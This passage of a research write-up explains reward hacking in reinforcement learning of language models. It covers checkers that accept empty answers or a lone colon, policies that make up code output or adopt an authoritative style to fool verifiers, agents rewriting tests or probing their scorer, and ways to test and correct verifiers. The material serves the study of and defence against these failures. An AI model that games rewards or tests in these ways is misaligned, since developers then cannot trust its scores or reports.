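| Zhao and colleagues' 7B checker | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

As an answer checker, Qwen2.5-72B judged about 94 per cent of ordinary answers correctly, but on one set of school arithmetic problems it accepted a lone colon as correct 90.8 per cent of the time. Both results can hold because ordinary answers almost never consist of just a colon. In another case of extremal Goodhart, a policy under training can start producing such answers, which become more common once a few earn a reward.

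A hybrid like Huang and colleagues' does not automatically prevent this, because the matcher would reject a colon but the hybrid would then pass it to the model. Huang and colleagues found that blank or garbled text easily fooled every checker that writes out its reasoning. Checkers that give a verdict directly were more robust, and a training run with one of them showed no reward hacking.

Zhao and colleagues' own checker is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They added 20,000 answers, each cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong, to 160,000 existing training examples. None of the added answers was identical to any of the ten test phrases, so the checker had learned something more general than a list of banned openings. It may still be vulnerable to other tricks, such as phrases that typically come at the end of a solution, which the researchers did not study.

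Some simpler precautions gave mixed results. Leaving the question out of the checker's prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of empty answers from 87.6 per cent to zero on school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on general reasoning questions. A capable model that sees the question may be solving the arithmetic problem itself, finding that its solution matches the recorded answer, and losing track of what it was supposed to check. Having the checker reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall acceptance rate from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent.

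### Passing tests and correct code

Developers usually check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the expected results. These tests give a reward that is easy to compute, but passing them shows only that the program works on those inputs. For example, a function meant to find the largest number in a list might start with 0 as the largest number so far. It would pass tests on [3, 8, 5] and [10, 2], but for [−4, −7] it would return 0 instead of −4.

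More tests help, but less than one might expect. A program that fails on 5 per cent of possible inputs has a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tests. Training makes incorrect programs that pass more common than they would be by chance, because it rewards any program that passes. For instance, correctness barely improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for passing two simple tests. Tests can also reject correct programs, for example by requiring a specific error message that is not included in the task description.

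Tests become even less reliable when a model can edit files and run commands. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes exploiting a judge's blind spots from changing how performance is measured, for instance by rewriting the tests. Agents can also investigate how they are scored when they are not being trained. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July incident seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their scorer worked.

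## Conditions under which a proxy reward can be verified

A program can compare every result with a recorded answer and still reward the wrong thing. Whether such a reward remains reliable under optimisation depends on six conditions. Each can fail on its own, and a developer can test all six.

### Six conditions and their tests

*A known answer exists apart from the policy's output.* One can test this by having people or a program rework a sample of the recorded answers from the original source and counting the disagreements. LineupRL meets the condition because its designers know which series they charted, but methods that treat the policy's own most common answer as correct fail it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a majority-vote run in which the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260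 steps while the reward kept rising.

*Checking an output is easier than producing it.* One way to test this is to have the same model produce and check outputs for the same items, then compare its error rates as well as its speed, since a quick check that is often wrong is no help. A finished Sudoku is easier to check than to produce. An essay may not be, because fact-checking every statement in it can take longer than writing it. Both examples are from Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025).

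*The verifier cannot reach the answer without the output.* A blank output, a vague one and a good one written for a different prompt should all score no better than chance. CapRL's filter enforces something close to this by discarding questions that a model can answer without the image. LineupRL's first distractors failed this test because the verifier usually found the true series without a caption. Zhang and colleagues also ran their forecasting test with captions swapped between series. This is a stricter control than a blank because it exposes captions that describe only what every series in the dataset has in common.

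*The check separates close alternatives.* To test this, an evaluator changes one fact in each of a set of correct outputs and counts how often the original scores higher, with ties as failures. A text-recognition reward passes if it scores "OPEN DALY" below "OPEN DAILY". Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that fails because it accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. The test also needs pairs that differ only in form, which should score the same. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same correct answers after a rewrite that changed only their form.

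*The check covers the dimensions that matter.* A developer can test this by planting one fault of each kind that readers care about and seeing whether the reward falls, then asking people who haven't seen the criteria to rank some outputs. The problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, which Wei mentions, meets the condition because only the hexagon's size matters. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied did not meet it. Even a formal proof can fail to meet it, because a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem the mathematician had in mind.

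*The verifier's errors do not grow as the policy learns.* Developers can check this by measuring the errors on the policy's own outputs at the start, middle and end of training. If the verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers, an estimate from 200 wrong answers will usually be within 4 percentage points of the true rate, which is enough to detect a doubling but not a slow drift. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete programming tests wrongly rewarded some programs, but the problem did not grow over 800 steps, unlike the weak rubric verifier's errors.

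A panel of models is a poor substitute for people or a program in this last test because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading model judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

### Fixed error rates

Suppose the policy is right with probability $q$. The verifier accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers (false positives) and rejects a share $m$ of right ones (false negatives). An answer earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. It can earn the 1 by being right and escaping rejection, or by being wrong and slipping through, so the expected reward is

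$$q(1-m) + (1-q)f = f + q(1 - f - m)$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove the same relation for a single answer. The factor $1-f-m$, known as Youden's index or $J$, is the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. With $f = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, $J$ is 0.7:

| Share of right answers | Reward, perfect verifier | Reward, imperfect verifier |
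|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The imperfect reward still rises whenever the policy improves, but only 70 per cent as much as a perfect reward would. GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so the constant $f$ cancels and only the smaller slope remains.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out in a simplified model of GRPO training. If $J$ is positive, the policy moves towards always being right. If $J$ is zero, it drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it gets worse. They added random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python programs, and the direction of learning changed at $J = 0$, as predicted. They conclude that, as long as $J$ is positive, noise affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

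The rate can matter a great deal, though. In their model, once the policy is nearly always right, the share of wrong answers falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps if the verifier has no false negatives, but only in inverse proportion to the number of steps if it has any. With false negatives, cutting the remaining errors to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps, rather than about three times as many. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which becomes tiny when almost every answer earns 1. False negatives keep it larger, so the updates are weaker.

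Experiments with random errors mostly agree. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped for 40 per cent of the questions, against 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about whether the gain from random rewards came from the way training clips its updates, from benchmark problems in the model's earlier training data, or from the model's existing strength. Until they settle this, a developer who sees a score rise should train a second model on random rewards before attributing the rise to the verifier.

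To correct for known error rates, Cai and colleagues subtract $f$ from the reward and divide by $J$. In the example above, an accepted answer then earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. The researchers apply the correction after GRPO's rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it. A second version needs only $m$, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Both versions assume that the error rates do not depend on what the answer looks like.

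### Styles that raise the error rate

Now suppose the policy can also write in an authoritative style that impresses the verifier. The average rewards might be:

| | Plain style | Authoritative style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Within each style, right answers receive a higher reward than wrong ones, so $J$ is positive in both. But a wrong answer in the authoritative style receives a higher reward than a right answer in the plain style. This happens whenever the authoritative style's false-positive rate exceeds $1-m$ for plain answers.

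A policy that is right 60 per cent of the time receives a reward of 0.52 in the plain style and 0.93 in the authoritative one. Once it has switched to the authoritative style, becoming right every time would add only 0.02, so learning nearly stops. If that style also makes the answer harder to work out and accuracy falls to 20 per cent, the policy still receives 0.91.

An audit before training would probably miss this problem. If one in a hundred wrong answers is initially written in the authoritative style, the overall false-positive rate is 10.8 per cent, barely above 10. As with heavy-tailed errors, the outputs that cause the problem are rare at first, so an audit should include the highest-scoring outputs as well as a random sample.

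Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced both outcomes in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and altered a correct verifier so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and mostly still did the arithmetic properly. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6 per cent with the unaltered verifier, 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python".

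To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues took the untrained model's answers that contained a given phrase and averaged their true advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer really was than its group. Phrases that went with better answers led to a plateau, even if they were initially rare. Phrases that went with worse answers led to collapse if they were common and tended to die out if they were rare. Developers can calculate this average before training, but only for a phrase they already suspect and only if they have the correct answers.

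The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well models would train. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer within a fixed fraction of the correct one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the model's accuracy levelled off. The researchers then halved the range by accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start but trained worse models, probably because it consistently rewarded errors in the same direction.

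False negatives did less damage because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. The OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

These word triggers are artificial, but natural verifiers can fail in the same way. In Gupta and Joshi's ten runs on mathematics problems, only the random seed differed, yet five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe. Fine-tuning the judge on the known tricks prevented the collapses, but a new search found other tricks that worked up to 31 per cent of the time.

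Occasional use of a perfect verifier also helps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, with one used at every tenth step, training runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, which would be expensive if the verifier were a person.

### Verifier's law

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions to the same problem can be ranked by how good they are.

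He also points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, checking the solution to a hard mathematics problem only requires comparing answers, and good tests save people from reading code line by line. The questions and reference captions for image captioning serve the same purpose, though any mistakes in them carry over into the check.

Wei's main evidence for the law is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks that are easy to verify. But he notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify have difficulty becoming popular, which leaves few cases that could have shown the law to be false. He also calls the relation "proportional", which can't be literal because neither quantity has a unit.

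Wei's law predicts how fast a score will rise more convincingly than whether the score will continue to reflect quality. Fast, parallel checking lets a developer optimise more, which makes good proxies easier to use and bad ones easier to exploit. Caption length, for instance, is quick to measure, objective and continuous. Wei's requirement that the check track quality would rule it out, but only if a developer tests that relation on outputs from the trained policy. None of his five properties explicitly requires that blank outputs fail or that the check remain accurate after training.

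Averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems can rank models, but when GRPO samples eight answers to one problem and all of them fail, the average doesn't show which was closest to being right. Running several separate checks on each output can show this, as when Xing and colleagues ask more than one question about a caption.

### Accuracy as a predictor of the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of ranked answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this accuracy predicts the results of using the model. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones.

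A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 was a good guide to its performance in best-of-n sampling. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, their RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. The researchers used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had been built from a different model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe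 to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, which is all that best-of-n uses, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose three answers improve from first to last. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them correctly but changes the policy very slowly. One that scores them 0, 2.0 and 1.8 swaps the last two but strongly discourages the worst answer. Razin and colleagues prove that low variance in the scores of a policy's likely answers slows learning, however accurate the reward model is.

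In their main experiment, they used a large reward model as the gold reward and trained five smaller ones, which ranked the policy's own answers with 59 to 66 per cent accuracy. They made a sixth by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order, so its accuracy was 100 per cent. Training on it raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers.

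The negative sign means little, because there were only six reward models and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate and slow. One training pass is also too short for much overoptimisation. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off earlier under the imperfect reward models and could fall. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy predicted the early gains best, with a correlation of 0.94. The main experiment used a training method that does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, which should offset some of the slowness.

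Accuracy is more useful for ruling out bad verifiers than for choosing among good ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges of 81 per cent accuracy or less made the policy worse, while training with judges of 92 per cent or more improved it. In another study, switching to a much more accurate answer checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A short training run with the intended policy, scored by a trusted measure, tests a verifier more directly than any benchmark.

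### A reward for meeting summaries

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to summarise meetings from their transcripts. In one meeting, a product team moves a launch from 17 May to 3 May, asks Priya to send the budget by Friday, and discusses hiring a contractor without deciding. Tom objects that the new date leaves too little time for testing.

Before training, two people who attended each meeting agree on a short record of its decisions, tasks and open questions. A record written by a model from the transcript could repeat the policy's misreadings. As in CapRL, the developer turns the record into multiple-choice questions, which a language model answers after seeing only the summary.

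One summary reads: "The launch is now on 3 May. Priya will send the budget by Friday. The team agreed to hire a contractor." If the four questions cover the launch date, who will send the budget, its deadline and the contractor, the summary scores 0.75 because its last sentence is wrong. Correcting that sentence raises the reward to 1. Both versions omit Tom's objection, but this doesn't lower the reward because none of the questions cover it.

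The questions need the same tests as any others. The developer should drop every question that the language model can answer from another meeting's summary. If budgets are always due on Friday, for example, last week's summary would also give the right deadline. The wrong options should be things that people mentioned, such as 17 May, so that the model can't rule them out using a vague summary. Changing "discussed" to "agreed" in a correct summary should lower its reward.

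Statements outside the record are harder to check, because searching a whole transcript for support can take longer than writing the sentence. The developer can make this easier by requiring each statement to cite a line of the transcript. A program confirms that the line exists, and a model judges whether it supports the statement. The policy can exploit that judgement through ambiguous wording. For example, "The team aligned on a contractor" could describe either a discussion or a decision, and if the model accepts it in both cases, the policy will learn to write that way. People should therefore regularly check a sample of accepted statements from the current policy.

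| Part of the summary | What a procedure can check | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions, tasks and deadlines | Agreement with the record | Whether the record is right |
| Other factual statements | Whether the cited line exists and, less reliably, supports the statement | Whether the model's verdicts are still accurate |
| Objections | Whether the summary mentions those in the record | Whether it represents them fairly |
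| Selection and tone | Length | What matters, and what to leave out |

Adding Tom's objection to the record would let the developer check that the summary mentions it. But "Tom raised a concern about testing" and "Tom complained about the date" could both pass this check, and Tom would probably accept only the first. The developer also cannot use a recorded answer to decide whether a remark about a colleague's illness belongs in the summary.

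The developer needs two groups of people to answer these questions. Those who attended the meeting can judge whether the summary is fair, but they may unknowingly fill its gaps from memory. Those who missed it can say whether they would know what to do next, but not whether the summary misled them. Both groups should compare summaries from earlier and later in training without seeing the rewards, and the developer should keep their choices out of the training data. If people stop preferring the later summaries while the reward is still rising, the developer should stop training.
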